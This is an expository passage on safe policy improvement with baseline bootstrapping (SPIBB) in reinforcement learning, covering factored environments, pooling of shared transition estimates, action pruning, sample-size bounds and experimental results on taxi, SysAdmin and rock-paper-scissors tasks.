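A learner that knows the environment's structure can use more data for each estimate. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping in Factored Environments* (Simão and Spaan, 2019) studies problems in which several features describe each state and the next value of a feature depends on only a few of the others. Its example is a heating system for three rooms in a row. The first room shares a wall only with the second, so its next temperature does not depend directly on the third room's. A learner can therefore predict the first room's next temperature from every record with the same temperatures in the first two rooms,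 whatever the temperature in the third. If each room has ten temperature levels, each of these estimates uses about ten times as much data.

Simão and Spaan call each distribution that the learner has to estimate a *transition component*. Their version of SPIBB changes the policy at a state-action pair only if every component involved has enough observations. For a feature with d possible values, the required number is

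m = ( 2k² / ε² ) × log( q 2^d / δ ),

where k is the number of features, q the number of components, and ε the permitted error in the transition probabilities. The exponent is now the number of values of one feature instead of the number of states.

One of their test problems, SysAdmin, has eight computers in a ring, each either working or not. With 256 states and nine actions, it has 2,304 state-action pairs. A computer's next condition depends on its current condition, its two neighbours and whether the administrator reboots it, so there are at most 16 cases per computer. At δ = 0.05, the factor k² makes the required count about three times as high as in the ordinary version. But each step provides an observation for all eight computers, and a case occurs on average 144 times as often as a particular state-action pair. If the data are spread evenly, the same guarantee takes about 46 times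 fewer steps.

In their experiments, Simão and Spaan again chose low thresholds, between 10 and 50, by trial. The next table shows the results for a simulated taxi with 500 states after 50 recorded episodes, over 1,000 repetitions.

| Method | Mean | 1%-quantile |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −25.9 | −27.1 |
| Basic RL | −16.4 | −27.2 |
| Πb-SPIBB | −24.4 | −26.5 |
| Π≤b-SPIBB | −16.6 | −19.7 |
| Basic RL, factored | 5.6 | −4.7 |
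| Πb-SPIBB, factored | −5.9 | −9.7 |
| Π≤b-SPIBB, factored | −1.1 | −4.3 |

The factored version of each method had a higher mean and a better 1%-quantile. Pooling data makes the estimates themselves more accurate, which a tighter proof does not. Factored Basic RL had the highest mean and a 1%-quantile close to the best, so at this dataset size knowing the structure mattered more than the safety restriction. With only a few episodes, however, factored Basic RL produced policies worse than the baseline. Factored Πb-SPIBB improved on the baseline from 20 episodes, while the ordinary version needed 50.

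Factoring also lets SPIBB improve on a baseline that always takes the same action in a given state, which the ordinary version cannot do. The factored version can predict what an untried action will do by using data from other states where the relevant features had the same values. Simão and Spaan tested this on SysAdmin with a baseline that always took the second-best action, and only the factored methods improved on it. The user has to know in advance which features affect which, and the guarantee fails if they are wrong.

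### Shared probabilities and shared errors

Engelen and colleagues measured how much data SPIBB saves by pooling observations from state-action pairs with the same transition probabilities. In their version of the 25-square grid, a move from any square succeeds with probability p and goes in each of the other three directions with probability (1 − p)/3. Observations from all 100 state-action pairs can therefore be used to estimate p. With a threshold of 200, pooling let SPIBB improve on the baseline with less than a hundredth of the data.

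Their other technique, removing actions that cannot be optimal, needs no data. For each state, they calculate the return the learner could secure if every transition led to the worst possible next state. For each action, they calculate the return if every transition led to the best one. For example, if a state has an exit worth 0, they drop any action that leads to −5 at best. On the taxi task and a version of Pac-Man, this reduced the data needed by a factor of about 100. A more exact test would remove more actions but is too slow at present. One solver took six hours to show that it could not remove a particular action, and another had no answer after twelve.

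Pooling can make the worst runs worse, because a wrong estimate affects every pair that shares it. An unlucky dataset can therefore spoil the policy in many states at once. In three of the five environments, the average of the worst runs fell below the baseline for some dataset sizes, and it fell further with pooling than without. In one of these, a game of rock-paper-scissors, raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 made the shortfall smaller while preserving most of the reduction in data needed.

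Engelen and colleagues point out that all the losses stayed within the tolerated ζ, but this is a very weak test in this game. The game has 20 rounds, each worth +1, 0 or −1. The opponent plays its favourite move 40% of the time and the others 30% each, so a player can expect to gain or lose at most 0.1 per round. The expected scores of the best and worst policies therefore differ by only about 4, while the tolerated loss is about 41 at the lower threshold and 19 at the higher one.

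A useful guarantee is feasible in this game, however. Reducing the tolerated loss to 1 would take about 360,000 observations of each distinct distribution. There are only three distributions, one for each move the player may have made in the previous round. Every game adds 20 observations, so about 55,000 recorded games would be enough. Without pooling, each of the nearly 4,000 state-action pairs would need 360,000 observations.
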